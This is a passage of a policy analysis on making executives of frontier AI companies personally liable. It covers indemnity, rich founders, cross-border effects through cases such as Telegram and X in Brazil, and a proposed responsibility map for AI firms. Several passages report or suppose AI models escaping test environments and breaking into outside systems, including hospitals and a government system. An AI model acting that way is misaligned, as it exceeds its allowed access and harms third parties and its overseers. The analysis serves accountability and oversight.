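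If she knew the launch was illegal, the three systems give similar results, but only because she fought the case to a final judgment. In Delaware, she could have settled without admitting anything. The other directors might then have decided that she had acted in good faith and had the company pay the $10m. American regulators sometimes block such payments. The SEC's standard settlement makes the defendant promise not to accept reimbursement or insurance money for the penalty.

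The Delaware row applies to most frontier AI companies, even if the penalty comes from abroad. The British restrictions apply to British companies, so their wording seems to let an American parent pay a fine for a director of its British subsidiary. Australia's rule also covers related companies, so the parent could not pay for officers of its Australian subsidiary. But the rule doesn't appear to stop a Delaware company from paying an Australian penalty for its own chief executive if she holds no post in the Australian subsidiary.

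A country that wants a foreign executive to bear a fine herself needs a way to stop her company from paying it. Australia's High Court approved one method in 2018, when it held that a judge could order a union official to pay a penalty personally and not to accept the money from his union. The decision was about an industrial relations statute, and such an order is harder to enforce if the executive and the company are both in California.

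### Founders with large fortunes or voting control

A $10m penalty would ruin many executives but hardly trouble the richest founders. For a founder worth $20bn, it is 0.05% of her wealth, like $100 to somebody with $200,000. In the early draft of the New England study, Koudijs and Salisbury found that liability had the strongest effect on bankers in the middle of the wealth distribution. This is plausibly because the poorest bankers had little to lose either way, while the richest still had plenty at stake after the law protected their wives' property. That is different from being too rich to care about a fine, but it is still a reason not to assume that the average result applies to billionaires.

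Elon Musk's dispute with the SEC is a closer example. In 2018 the SEC accused him of misleading investors by tweeting that he had secured the money to take Tesla private. He settled without admitting wrongdoing, paid $20m himself, and stepped down as chairman for at least three years. Tesla paid another $20m. Musk remained chief executive and later said the tweet had been "worth it". He may have been joking, but he kept arguing with the SEC about his tweets for years.

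A very rich founder can also insure a company's directors. In 2020 Tesla decided that directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance was too expensive, and Musk agreed to cover its directors personally for a year, up to $100m. Directors who depend on the founder's money for protection may be slow to challenge the founder. If AI exclusions make ordinary policies scarce, other companies might be tempted to do the same.

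Founders with voting control also have much less to fear from their boards, because they can replace the directors. Most executives who cause a scandal can expect to lose their jobs or part of their pay, whether or not a regulator fines them. In British banking, the PRA counted nearly 400 events between 2014 and 2018 that led banks to cut somebody's variable pay, although it couldn't show that the Senior Managers Regime had increased the number.

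She may also need no formal post. Nevada changed its law in May 2025 to protect controlling shareholders as well as directors and officers. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *In Nevada, Controlling Shareholders Are Off the Hook* (2026) explains that a controlling shareholder's only duty now is to avoid pressuring a director into a serious breach of duty over a deal that benefits the shareholder. A founder of a Nevada company who gave up every title but kept most of the votes would face little risk from a shareholder suit over a reckless launch. Prosecutors and injured outsiders could still pursue her if she had taken part in the decision to launch.

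Prison and disqualification are more promising than financial penalties, because a billionaire cannot pay somebody else to serve a sentence, and a ban that covers indirect control would take away power that money can't easily replace. Musk's settlement with the SEC took away only one of his two posts. However, the evidence is weakest for these penalties. The New England study is about financial liability, the British bank regulators have rarely punished anyone, and the one good study of a law that threatens chief executives with prison found no clear fall in deaths.

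The findings probably apply best to the executives around the founder. A chief security officer or head of product is usually not so rich that a fine is trivial and, like the bankers, can lose a career. A founder who controls all the votes still needs these executives to test the model and run the launch, and it is harder to ship over the objections of someone who would be personally liable for agreeing. She can replace an executive who refuses, but the replacement would face the same liability and would want to know why the last person left.

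## Does liability in one country change what a company does elsewhere?

An executive who could go to prison in France might make her product safer for everyone, or only for French users. Spillover happens when liability in one country changes a company's conduct in another. Nobody seems to have measured spillover for AI executives, so most of the cases in this section come from messaging apps, social media and app stores.

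### When a company splits its product

A company that faces a strict rule in one country can follow it worldwide, follow it only in that country, or leave. It can also stay and refuse to comply, but a determined government may block the service, which forces the company out.

A company facing strict rules in one country can sell a strict version only there, which adds engineering, testing and support costs, or sell it everywhere, which loses sales in countries that don't require it. The company will split its product when a separate version costs less than the strict version would lose elsewhere. It will stay in the country only if its business there is worth more than the cheaper option. The legal scholar Anu Bradford uses similar reasoning to explain the "Brussels effect", in which companies adopt European rules worldwide because dividing their products would be too expensive.

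In an invented example, one country makes executives liable for illegal images that their AI models generate. A strict filter would stop those images but also block many harmless ones. Running a separate filter for that country costs the company $50m a year, while using the strict filter worldwide would lose it $400m a year in other countries. The company therefore uses the strict filter only in that country, and people elsewhere gain nothing. If engineers made the filter accurate enough to lose only $20m a year elsewhere, the company would use it everywhere. A harsher penalty would not have the same effect, because it would give the company more reason to obey the rule in the strict country, or to leave, but no more reason to apply it anywhere else.

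Suppose the country instead requires a safety test before a company starts training a new model. The company can't split this decision by country, because it has one training run and sells the resulting model everywhere. The test causes a delay that costs $300m. If the country's market is worth $2bn, the company accepts the delay, and customers all over the world get a model that has passed the test. If the market is worth only $100m, the company leaves it and trains the model without the test. But if four countries of that size required the same test, their markets would be worth $400m together, enough to make the company accept the delay.

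The rule is based on the assumption that a company can escape a country's law by leaving. This holds for a filter but may not for an AI agent that breaks into computers. OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government system during testing, and could have done so even if the company had no Australian customers.

### The executive's own exposure

A company compares the financial costs of its options, but its chief executive may also consider her own risk of prison. In the filter example, a worldwide filter costs the company $350m a year more than splitting the product. If she owns 0.1% of the shares, her part of that cost is $350,000. She might accept it if she fears that people in the strict country will disguise their location to reach the looser version, and that prosecutors will blame her. A founder with 40% of the shares would bear $140m of the cost and might prefer to take the risk.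 Personal liability in one country may therefore have more effect on what a company does elsewhere if hired managers run it, provided that the board lets them spend the money.

An executive's fear of liability in a country also depends on whether she travels or owns property there. Even if she never visits, the authorities can threaten her local staff, but she can remove that threat by closing the office, without changing the product.

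### Telegram after Pavel Durov's arrest

The best evidence of spillover comes from Telegram, which had a reputation for ignoring the police when France arrested its founder, Pavel Durov, on 24 August 2024. After holding him for four days, France charged him with complicity in crimes that people had committed through the app, including drug trafficking and the distribution of sexual images of children, and barred him from leaving the country.

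About a month after his arrest, Durov announced that Telegram would give the authorities users' phone numbers and IP addresses in response to valid legal requests (Fortune, 2024). Telegram had previously mentioned such disclosures in its privacy policy only for terrorism cases, and claimed it had never made any, according to 404 Media's *Telegram Confirms it Gave U.S. User Data to the Cops* (2024).

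The table shows how many requests Telegram met in three countries in 2024. It combines Telegram's own figures from The New Arab's *Surge in Telegram user data passed to French authorities*, Gizmodo's *After Founder’s Arrest, Telegram Began Sharing Info on Thousands More Users* (2025) and 404 Media (2025).

| Country | Requests met, January–September | Requests met, October–December |
|---|---|---|
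| France | 220, of which 210 after June | 673 |
| United States | 14 | 886 |
| India | 6,992 | 7,649 |

In Britain, more than 98% of the requests that Telegram met in 2024 came in the last three months of the year, compared with 79% in Finland and 74% in Belgium. The increase continued into the first quarter of 2025, when Telegram handed over data on 22,777 users, up from 5,826 a year earlier, according to a newsletter by Shelton (2025) of the Freedom of the Press Foundation. Volunteers collected the figures behind these totals from an automated account on Telegram, and SecurityWeek notes that many countries are missing.

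Durov denied that much had changed. In a post on Telegram (2024), he wrote that the company had been able to disclose such data since 2018, and that the European figures rose because more authorities had started using the correct contact address. The Indian figures support part of this, since Telegram was already meeting more than 2,000 requests a quarter there. But a European contact address can't explain why the number of American requests Telegram met rose from 14 in nine months to 886 in the next three.

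Telegram seems to have treated countries differently before Durov's arrest. It cooperated in India, which Durov calls its largest market, but very little in the United States or France. After the arrest, it started to treat other countries more like India.

The figures probably exaggerate the change in Telegram's attitude, because they count only the requests it met. Police forces that had given up on Telegram may have tried again after the arrest was widely reported. Even so, new requests would not have produced these numbers if Telegram had kept ignoring them.

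The timing and the subject both suggest that the arrest caused the change. One reason for the arrest was Telegram's unwillingness to provide user data in a child abuse investigation, and Telegram began providing user data afterwards. Earlier pressure had achieved much less. An American child-protection centre told investigators that it had sent Telegram 400 reports in 2023 alone. When investigators asked Durov why he had not acted on press coverage of abuse, he replied that there was "never anything solid" in the newspapers, according to eNCA's *Telegram boss admits 'seriousness' of French allegations*, an AFP report. He also said that he had realised how serious the allegations were only in custody, although a suspect who wants to look cooperative has good reason to say that.

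Telegram also switched off "People Nearby", a feature for finding users in the same area. Investigators suspected that drug dealers and pimps were using it. Durov argued that people in most countries used it for good purposes, but when he announced its removal, he said that fewer than 0.1% of users had ever used it. Since removing it everywhere affected so few users, Telegram had no reason to maintain a separate version of the app for France.

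The splitting rule explains the disclosures less well. Telegram answers requests one at a time, so it could have helped the French police and kept ignoring the Americans with almost no extra effort. Perhaps Durov realised that another country could arrest him the next time he landed there. Telegram may also have lost few users by cooperating, in which case it had little to gain by refusing.

Telegram has continued to cooperate with France. In November 2026 a Paris court tried seven members of a Telegram channel that had called for the rape and murder of women. Lautier (2026), in *Sept masculinistes jugés à Paris, Telegram a livré leurs données*, reports that Telegram closed the channel and supplied data that helped investigators identify 58 members. That investigation began in late 2025, and France lifted its restrictions on Durov's travel in November 2025. He therefore seems to have kept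 cooperating even when he was free to stay in Dubai, where he lives. But he still faces charges. Judges questioned him for the fourth time on 8 July 2026, according to Point.md's *Pavel Durov a fost din nou audiat la Paris* (2026), and his lawyers say there is still no evidence to support the charges.

Durov has reacted very differently to Russia. In February 2026, Russian state newspapers complained that Telegram had answered more than 5,000 requests from EU countries in a year while ignoring Russia's (The Insider, *Russia’s security agencies are looking into Telegram founder Pavel Durov*, 2026). On 29 July, Russia's security service charged him with aiding terrorism and put him on an international wanted list. He could face life in prison (Daily Excelsior, *Russia charges Telegram founder Pavel Durov with aiding terrorism*). Telegram responded by posting a picture of him making an obscene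 gesture (CBS News, *Russia charges Telegram founder Pavel Durov with aiding terrorism, seeks his arrest*).

Durov formally faces a far worse threat from Russia than from France, but Russia does not have him in custody, and he can avoid going there. Obeying Russia's security service would also hurt Telegram much more than obeying a French judge, because many people use the app to avoid governments like Russia's. The French case is therefore evidence about the effect of arresting a founder, and it doesn't show that a criminal charge alone would have had the same effect.

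### Threats against local staff

Governments that cannot reach a founder sometimes threaten the company's local employees instead. In Brazil, Russia and India, such threats led companies to make local changes or close an office, but not to make their products safer elsewhere.

In 2024 Alexandre de Moraes, a judge on Brazil's Supreme Court, ordered X to block accounts that he linked to misinformation, but Elon Musk refused. In August, X published what it said was a secret order from Moraes that threatened its representative in Brazil with arrest and a fine of 20,000 reais (about $3,650) a day, according to TechSpot (2024). ABC News' *X announces suspension of Brazil operations, alleging ‘censorship orders’* reported that X then removed all its remaining staff from Brazil but kept the service running.

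The Washington Examiner's *X closes Brazil office, citing judge’s ‘censorship orders’* notes that X claimed its Brazilian staff had no control over what it blocked. If so, Moraes was threatening people who could not have obeyed him, and X could protect them without blocking any accounts.

But Brazilian law requires internet companies to have a legal representative in the country. X missed the court's 29 August deadline to name a new one (DW, *Brazil may soon shut down Musk's X after deadline expires*, 2024), and Moraes had the whole platform blocked (International IDEA, *Social media platform X is blocked in Brazil*, 2024). The court also took money from X and from Starlink, Musk's satellite internet business, to pay the fines. Musk had backed down by late September (GZERO Media, 2024). X named a representative, paid what it owed and blocked the accounts for users in Brazil, and the court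 let the service return in October.

The order of events suggests that X closed its Brazilian office because of the threat of arrest, but complied because it was losing money and users. It complied only in Brazil, as the splitting rule predicts. X already had the software to hide an account in one country, so a separate Brazilian version cost it almost nothing.

Apple and Google gave way to Russia much faster. On 17 September 2021, the first day of a parliamentary election, they removed an app made by allies of Alexei Navalny, the jailed opposition leader, from their Russian stores. The app told voters which candidates had the best chance of beating the ruling party. Russian officials had been demanding its removal for weeks. According to press reports at the time, the companies complied after officials threatened to prosecute their employees in Russia, naming some of them. People elsewhere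 could still download the app.

Russia had also been threatening to fine the companies for some time. The threat to named employees came just before the companies complied, so it is the more likely cause. The companies also had much less time than X to move anyone out of the country.

In February 2021, the Indian government ordered Twitter to block hundreds of accounts connected with farmers' protests. Twitter blocked some but restored them within hours. The government then warned that Twitter's employees could go to prison. On 10 February, Twitter said it had acted on more than 500 accounts, suspending some for breaking its own rules and hiding others only from users in India. It refused to block accounts belonging to journalists, news organisations, activists and politicians.

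New Indian rules that year also required large platforms to appoint a compliance officer living in India, who could face prosecution if the company broke the rules. Twitter missed the deadline in May and risked losing its protection from liability for users' posts. In June, police summoned the head of its Indian business over a video that users had shared. By August the government accepted that Twitter had appointed the required officers. The threat to employees may have contributed to Twitter's compliance, as may the prospect of lawsuits over users' posts or of a ban like the one India had imposed on TikTok a year earlier.

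These three governments wanted to restrict political speech, not make a product safer. That made spillover less likely, because removing Navalny's app or Indian protesters' accounts worldwide would have outraged users elsewhere. A demand to fix a dangerous AI model would cause less outrage, so a safety rule may spread further than these demands did.

### Where Grok's restrictions applied

The nearest example involving AI is Grok, the chatbot at the centre of the French case against Musk. In January 2026, after the wave of sexual images of real people, X said it had stopped the Grok account on its platform from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. It said the restriction applied "globally" and to all users, including paying subscribers.

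CBS News tested the claim later that month and found that Grok still let users in the United States, Britain and the EU digitally undress people without their consent, both in its separate app and through premium accounts on X. X's promise covered only the Grok account on the platform, so the results from the separate app don't necessarily contradict it, but the results from X itself are harder to explain. xAI responded to CBS News's request for comment with "Legacy media lies," which looked like an automatic reply.

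Grok did not refuse these edits in Britain and the EU, which suggests that the restriction was weak everywhere rather than secretly looser in America. The tests also show why a company's announcement is poor evidence of spillover. Detecting spillover requires testing the product in several countries, preferably before and after the change.

Musk's personal liability is also unlikely to explain the promise. X made it before French prosecutors summoned him, although they were already investigating. By January the images had caused an international scandal, and the British government was threatening to ban X if it didn't block the tool. Either the bad publicity or the fear of losing the British market could explain the promise, even if no executive was afraid of prison.

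### Which AI decisions stop at a border

Apart from Telegram's removal of a little-used feature, these cases mostly concern things a company can easily do differently in each country. Many of the most important AI safety decisions are harder to vary by country. The table applies the splitting rule to those decisions.

| Decision | Can the company confine it to one country? |
|---|---|
| Filtering a chatbot's answers or images | Yes, although users can disguise their location |
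| Checking users' ages | Yes |
| Giving user data to the police | Yes, one request at a time |
| Delaying a launch | Yes, but people abroad can still use the model in ways that harm the country |
| Training a finished model further, so that it refuses dangerous requests | Partly; the company can keep two versions if it pays to test and update both |
| Leaving certain data out of the main training run | No, unless it trains a second model |
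| Testing a model before the main training run | No |
| Isolating the computers on which it tests a model | No, because an escaped model can reach other countries over the internet |
| Protecting a model from thieves | No, because a stolen copy works anywhere |
| Publishing a model for anyone to download | No, because people can copy it across borders |

Suppose the hospital in the running example is in Sydney, and the chief executive fears liability under Australian law. She could delay the launch in Australia and go ahead in America. That might help her legal defence, but it would do little to protect the hospital, because the model broke in while working for a customer who could just as well be in Chicago.

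To protect it, she would have to repair the model before selling it to anybody. Once the company had paid for the repair, it would have little reason to sell the faulty version in America, unless the repair made the model perform worse. Liability in Australia could then protect hospitals in many other countries, but only if the Australian market or her fear of Australian prosecutors outweighed the $300m cost of the delay.

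A company that cannot split a decision may still be able to move it abroad. If one country punishes executives for careless tests within its borders, a laboratory can rent computers in another country and run the same tests there. This would be harder if the first country's law also covered tests abroad whenever the company sold the model in that country or the test caused harm there. Otherwise, an executive could reduce her legal risk by moving a test abroad, even though an escaped model could still reach computers in other countries, such as those of a hospital in Sydney.

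## How can responsibility be assigned to named people in advance?

The Senior Managers and Certification Regime requires British banks to settle who is responsible for what before anything goes wrong, which makes it harder for executives to blame one another afterwards. No country appears to have copied the whole regime for frontier AI companies, but most of it could be adapted to them.

### How the British regime works

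Parliament created the regime after the financial crisis, when regulators had struggled to hold senior bankers responsible for decisions that had passed through many committees. It began with banks and now covers most financial firms.

At present a bank cannot appoint a chief executive, a head of risk or another senior manager until one of its two regulators, the PRA or the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), has approved that person. The FCA's *Statements of responsibilities* (2024) explains that the bank must send a statement of responsibilities with the application, listing what the person will answer for. The bank must also keep a map of the whole firm, which under the FCA's *Management responsibilities maps* (2024) has to name the approved managers, the board and other senior staff, and show what each is responsible for. Readers of the map can then spot a job that two people each think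 belongs to the other.

If the bank breaks a rule, the regulator can penalise the senior manager responsible for that part of the business, provided the manager did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. The regulator must prove both that the bank broke the rule and that the manager fell short. In 2013 Parliament passed a tougher version that required managers to prove they had taken reasonable steps, but it replaced this in 2016 before regulators had used it. Under the tougher version, a manager without records would probably have lost. Under the current rule, the regulator still has to establish what the manager should have done, although missing records make this easier.

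Senior managers must also obey conduct rules, one of which has its own reasonable-steps test. The FCA forbids firms from paying fines it imposes on their staff, so the kind of indemnity that protects executives of Delaware companies would not cover a British banker's fine.

The regulators now want to shrink the regime. In October 2026 they proposed abolishing its "certification" part, under which firms check every year that less senior staff are fit for their jobs. Firms would only have to notify the regulator of appointments to some senior posts, according to National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026). Notified managers would have the same liability as approved ones. Chief executives would still need approval, and so would chief operations officers, because of the risks from AI and cyberattacks. If Parliament passes the necessary bill, the changes should take effect in the second half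 of 2027.

### Carlos Abarca and the failed computer migration

TSB, a bank with about 5.2 million customers, used to run on the computers of its former owner, Lloyds. After the Spanish bank Sabadell took it over, TSB decided to move to a new system that Sabadell's technology company, SABIS, would build and operate. SABIS relied on other suppliers.

Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, had run SABIS's Spanish business before joining the bank. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023), his statement of responsibilities covered TSB's information technology and the design and management of the migration. He was also in charge of the relationship with SABIS, and the bank's risk register named him as the owner of the risk that the migration would disrupt its services.

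Abarca played a key part in postponing the migration, which TSB had planned for November 2017. But TSB fell behind the new timetable too, and departed from some of its testing plans to keep to it. The bank had already moved a few services early and run into problems each time. Abarca did not make sure that TSB formally reassessed whether SABIS could do the job.

On 5 April 2018 SABIS sent a letter saying it was confident it would be ready. Some tests were unfinished, and one of four critical suppliers had not confirmed its readiness. Most of the suppliers' confirmations came with caveats about outstanding work. Abarca did not check whether SABIS had examined them critically, and he did not ask for an updated letter after the remaining tests were complete. On 17 April he told the board in a single paragraph that SABIS was prepared and that he was satisfied its confirmation was reliable. The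 board's papers did not include the letter.

TSB switched systems that weekend. The data moved successfully, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, and all 550 branches had problems. About 1.9 million customers were affected, and the bank took until December to resolve everything.

The PRA concluded that Abarca had failed to take reasonable steps to make TSB supervise SABIS properly, but did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless. It set his fine at £116,600, which was 15% of his annual income of about £777,000, and cut it to £81,620 because he settled. TSB paid £48.65m (£29.75m to the FCA and £18.9m to the PRA), according to Mishcon de Reya's *First SMCR fine imposed for failed IT migration in 2018* (2023). Abarca's fine was less than 0.2% of the bank's and equal to about five and a half weeks of his income.

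The fine was too small to deter a rich founder, but the case shows how much easier an investigation becomes when responsibilities are written down beforehand. The PRA could compare Abarca's responsibilities, the letter he received and the checks he made, without having to reconstruct who was in charge of SABIS or prove what he believed. Because he settled, no tribunal tested the PRA's reasoning. The PRA also faulted Abarca for his own assurance to the board. Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* points out that this left open whether a senior manager could be liable for misconduct by more junior staff.

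### Why Britain has no separate responsibility for AI

A few years ago, British regulators asked whether banks should have to make one senior manager responsible for AI. Most of the feedback was against it, according to *AI Governance Is Becoming a Named Accountability* (Noon, 2026). The regulators decided instead that whoever runs a business area also answers for the AI used in it. If a bank uses an AI system to decide who gets a loan, the head of retail lending is responsible for that system, even if she did not choose it and has no technical background.

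The manager therefore needs to know who tested the system, who monitors it and what happens when it makes a mistake. Noon, who advises boards on AI, says the manager acquired this responsibility without anybody updating her job description. If so, some managers may not realise they have it, which a written statement of responsibilities should prevent.

The regulators also have a broader reason for avoiding special rules. Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Financial Services* (2025) reports that the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, ruled them out in December 2025 because the technology changes "every three to six months". In a speech summarised in Mondaq's *AI And Financial Stability*, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, similarly argued that regulators who focus on outcomes don't need to predict how technology will develop. But she warned that risks are hard to fix once a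 technology is in use everywhere.

This approach suits a bank, where AI is one tool among many and each tool belongs to a department. It suits a frontier AI company much less well, because AI is the whole business. A single model passes through research, security and sales before it reaches a customer, so "whoever runs the business area" could mean any of three people. The British approach also concentrates on the firm that uses the model. If a faulty model wrongly turned down thousands of borrowers, the FCA could pursue the bank's head of lending, but normally not the executive at the AI company who released it.

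### A map for a frontier AI company

The regime can take different forms. The FCA applies a version to its own managers that leaves out some banking posts and rewords some responsibilities, as it explains in *Applying the Senior Managers Regime*. The table gives an illustrative version for the company in the hospital example. No company or regulator has adopted it.

| Responsibility | Named post | Decisions | Records that would show reasonable steps |
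|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs, and all tests before release | Head of research | Whether to start or stop a run; which tests to do, and with which safeguards switched off | Risk assessment written before the run; limits at which staff must stop; reasons for reducing any safeguard |
| Internal use | Chief technology officer | Which unreleased models the staff may use, and what those models can access | List of models and their permissions; logs of what they did; evidence that somebody reviewed the logs |
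| Release | Chief executive | Whether and when to launch | Full test results; written objections and her answer to each; conditions for withdrawing the model |
| Security | Chief security officer | Whether each test environment is isolated, including those of contractors; who can reach the model's files | Results of attempts to break out; repairs; inspections of contractors |
| Incident reports | Head of safety | Whether to tell regulators, victims and the board | Times at which staff noticed the incident, told the head of safety and reported it outside |
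| The map itself | Chair of the board | Whether any important job has no owner | Dated versions, signed by everyone named |

The chief executive is responsible for the release because she already makes that decision in practice, and the company should not be able to have a compliant vice-president sign instead. The head of safety is a better choice for incident reports than the company's top lawyer, whose job includes limiting its liability and who may see each report as an admission.

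Internal use needs its own entry because a company may use its best model for months before selling it. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) warns that regulators may not be able to see this use, and that AI systems could help develop their successors with less and less human supervision. If a rule covered only releases, nobody would be responsible for how the model was used during those months.

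The records should include bad news. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found Japan's nuclear industry had "strategically overlooked" uncomfortable facts before the Fukushima disaster while following formal procedures. They recommend that AI developers record the trade-offs they make between risks, and their reasons. In the hospital example, the most useful record would be the security chief's memo with the chief executive's written reply. A review that appears on the board's agenda but produces no real discussion would do little to show oversight, and Noon calls it evidence that oversight "was scheduled then skipped".

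A regulator could require its approval for everyone on the map, or merely require the company to notify it of their names. In banking, lawyers have warned that notification could let in unsuitable people, according to Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples*. For AI companies, notification still seems a better start. Few officials could judge who is competent to supervise a training run, and a government might abuse a veto over who runs such powerful companies. Approval is also slow. HM Treasury wants to cut the regulators' deadline for deciding on a senior banker from three months to two, but even two months is a long time for an AI company to go without a security chief. Anyone who fills the post temporarily should be liable from the first day.

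### A contractor's test goes wrong

Suppose the company hires a contractor to test an unreleased model's hacking skills, with some of its safeguards switched off. The contractor writes that its test environment is not connected to the internet, but it is, and the model gets into a delivery firm's computers. Nobody notices for four days. Anthropic's models entered other organisations' systems in much the same way, from test environments run by outside evaluators.

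The head of research would have to explain why the test was worth doing with the safeguards off, and the chief security officer would have to explain why she thought the environment was isolated. The contractor's message is much like the letter from SABIS, and the PRA took the view in Abarca's case that senior managers cannot outsource their responsibilities. If the chief security officer relied on the message alone, she would be in trouble. If she had somebody try to break out of the environment, and the contractor later changed the setup without telling her, she probably took reasonable steps.

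The four-day delay reveals a gap in the map. The head of safety is responsible for reporting incidents, but the table does not list anyone as responsible for watching for them during a contractor's test. Research might assume that security was watching, security might assume that the contractor was, and the head of safety cannot report an incident she has not heard about. The company should add monitoring to the security chief's statement and require the contractor to raise the alarm immediately. The chair is responsible for gaps in the map, so he would have to explain why nobody had noticed this one.

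None of these people would be liable under the British model unless the company had broken a rule. TSB had broken the PRA's rules on outsourcing, so the PRA could ask whether Abarca had done enough to prevent it. An AI version would need similar rules, such as duties to isolate hacking tests and to report an escape within a fixed time. Without them, investigators could use the map to identify who was responsible but would have no grounds for penalising anyone.

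### The White House accord

America has no such regime, but the leading companies have made commitments that overlap with one. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its main commitments.

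Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and deployment for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats, and to "ensure that its models do not hack or access technical systems in ...". An internal team is to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator is to make its own assessment. An independent committee of the board is to receive reports from all of them and make sure somebody acts on what they find.

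The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Trump has described the approach as corporate "self-policing" (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*, 2026). The government does not appoint the auditors, and there is no common testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). A company could therefore choose a lenient auditor and still keep its promise.

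The accord also gives these tasks to teams and committees, without requiring the company to name anyone who would be held responsible for a failure. Legislators could build on it by requiring each company to name the head of the internal team and the chair of the board committee, and by making both liable if they fail to take reasonable steps. The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the commitments into law as the technology develops.

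Even without legislation, the accord could matter in a civil suit. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards already have some legal force in America, because courts can decide for themselves what is reasonable instead of accepting an industry's normal practice. In 1932 a court held a tugboat's owner responsible for lost cargo partly because the boat had no working radio, although most tugs then had none. A company that signed the accord and then skipped the checks would struggle to argue that they were unreasonable. But the claim would mainly be against the company, and the claimant would still have to show that the missing checks caused the harm.

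### Objections to naming people in advance

A powerful founder could make the map meaningless. In the hospital example, the founder would not be on it, and the chief executive might sign whatever the founder wants. Britain's PRA has proposed a partial answer for banks. People who influence a bank from elsewhere in its group, without holding one of the listed posts, would become notified senior managers, according to National Law Review's *UK FCA and PRA Consult on Further Reforms* (2026). An AI regime could likewise include on the map anyone whose instructions the named managers usually follow.

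A founder who overrules a named manager would have to do so in writing and answer for the decision. If the founder refuses, the manager could tell the board committee and the regulator, and her report would be good evidence that she took reasonable steps. She might still lose her job, because the law can only partly protect her from dismissal, and it cannot make a founder who controls most of the votes listen to her.

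Critics of the banking regime complain, with some justification, about box-ticking. Several firms told HM Treasury that the annual certificates had become a formality. The FCA puts compliance costs at £434.5m a year and expects its reforms to cut them by about 53%, according to Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026). The biggest saving, £133m, would come from ending certification. The regulators evidently think they can drop most of the routine checks on ordinary staff and keep the personal liability of senior managers. An AI regime could leave out certification from the start. If it applied to six posts at each of ten companies, it would cover 60 people, compared with about 139,000 under the banking regime.

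A small regime could still produce defensive paperwork, because each of those 60 people could hire staff to write it. A regulator could discourage this by picking a few decisions each year and asking only for documents that existed when the manager made each decision.

Some decisions are shared, and naming one person may encourage the others to relax. TSB had divided responsibility for outsourcing between Abarca and another senior manager, but the PRA could still act against Abarca because SABIS was clearly his responsibility. The same approach could work in an AI company if each question has one owner. For example, the security chief could decide whether the environment is sealed, and the head of research could decide whether the test is worth the risk. This would also make penalties more effective. In the earlier example, not knowing which of four people to blame quadrupled the penalty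 needed to deter them, and naming one in advance would bring it back to $40m.

The objection is stronger when several sensible decisions together cause a disaster. The head of research might accept a dangerous test because he trusts the isolation, while the security chief accepts weaker isolation because she thinks the model is harmless. If both acted reasonably, only the company can be held liable. Making the chief executive responsible for everything would formally close the gap, but she cannot check every test herself. Britain may soon learn more about this trade-off, because the FCA plans to abolish the catch-all post that Abarca held and move its responsibilities to other senior managers. A&O Shearman's *The End Of Certification?* (2026) explains that those managers would have more scope to delegate and to rely on layers of management below them. Some firms that replied to HM Treasury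 feared that too few posts would leave gaps or overload the people who remained.

Finally, a regulator may not have enough technical staff to judge whether a manager's steps were reasonable. Abarca's case suggests it can sometimes manage without them. The PRA only had to show that he relied on a hopeful letter without checking it, not explain the coding faults in TSB's new system. An AI regulator could ask whether anybody had tried to break out of the contractor's test environment. But it would need experts to judge whether the attempt was any good, and AI companies can pay those experts far more than a government can.

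British financial regulators can order a bank to pay for an independent expert's report, and an AI regulator could have the same power. The regulator should choose the expert, whereas under the White House accord the company does. Britain's AI Security Institute also employs people who test frontier models, although it is not a regulator. A new regulator that does not yet have enough such people could begin with duties that are easy to check, such as the head of safety's duty to report an escape on time.

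## How should rules be designed when several countries can punish the same person?

A responsibility map that a company draws up for one regulator also shows prosecutors in other countries whom to pursue. Several countries may then punish one executive for the same decision. But if she stays in California, it is at least as likely that none of them will manage to punish her. Good rules have to deal with both problems. No country has yet tried such rules on an AI executive, so the evidence comes from ordinary company law and from cases about banks, bribery and cartels.

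### One launch and three hospitals

Suppose the chief executive in the hospital example lives in San Francisco and sits on the board of her Delaware company. In one week the model breaks into hospitals in Manchester, Lyon and Sydney, and a patient dies in Lyon. Ofcom, which regulates the company's chatbot, then asks for information, and she agrees to send a false answer.

French judges could investigate her for involuntary manslaughter. British prosecutors could charge her over the false answer. ASIC, the Australian regulator, could ask a court to fine her for breaching her duty of care and ban her from managing companies. At home, the FTC could seek an order against her, and shareholders could sue. The three hospitals could each claim damages. That makes eight possible proceedings, seven of them about the same launch.

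An executive who answers to several countries can usually meet all her duties by obeying the strictest rule everywhere. Her duties conflict only when one country forbids what another demands. Under a 1968 French law, anyone who sends commercial or technical documents abroad as evidence for a foreign case without using official channels risks six months in prison. If ASIC, Australia's corporate regulator, demanded test records from her company's Paris office, she might break French law by sending them and Australian law by refusing. She could ask ASIC to go through the French authorities, but that takes time.

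Investigators can also spoil one another's cases. In 2017 an American appeals court overturned the convictions of two British bankers because a key witness had read testimony that Britain's FCA had compelled the bankers to give. The FCA had acted lawfully, but American prosecutors could not build a case on compelled testimony. Ofcom can also compel executives to answer questions, so an interview in London could make it harder to convict the chief executive at home.

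Cumulative penalties are more common than conflicting duties, even within one country. TheLawyerMag's *Federal Court bans director for life despite earlier proceeds-of-crime conviction* describes an Australian case in which a court banned a director who already had a criminal conviction. The regulator could proceed because its case covered wider conduct than the criminal case.

### Double jeopardy across borders

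Most legal systems stop prosecutors from trying a person twice for the same crime, but this rule against double jeopardy usually applies only within one country. The U.S. Supreme Court confirmed in *Gamble v. United States* (2019) that federal prosecutors could charge a man whom a state had already convicted, because the two governments are separate sovereigns. The same reasoning applies to prosecutions by foreign countries.

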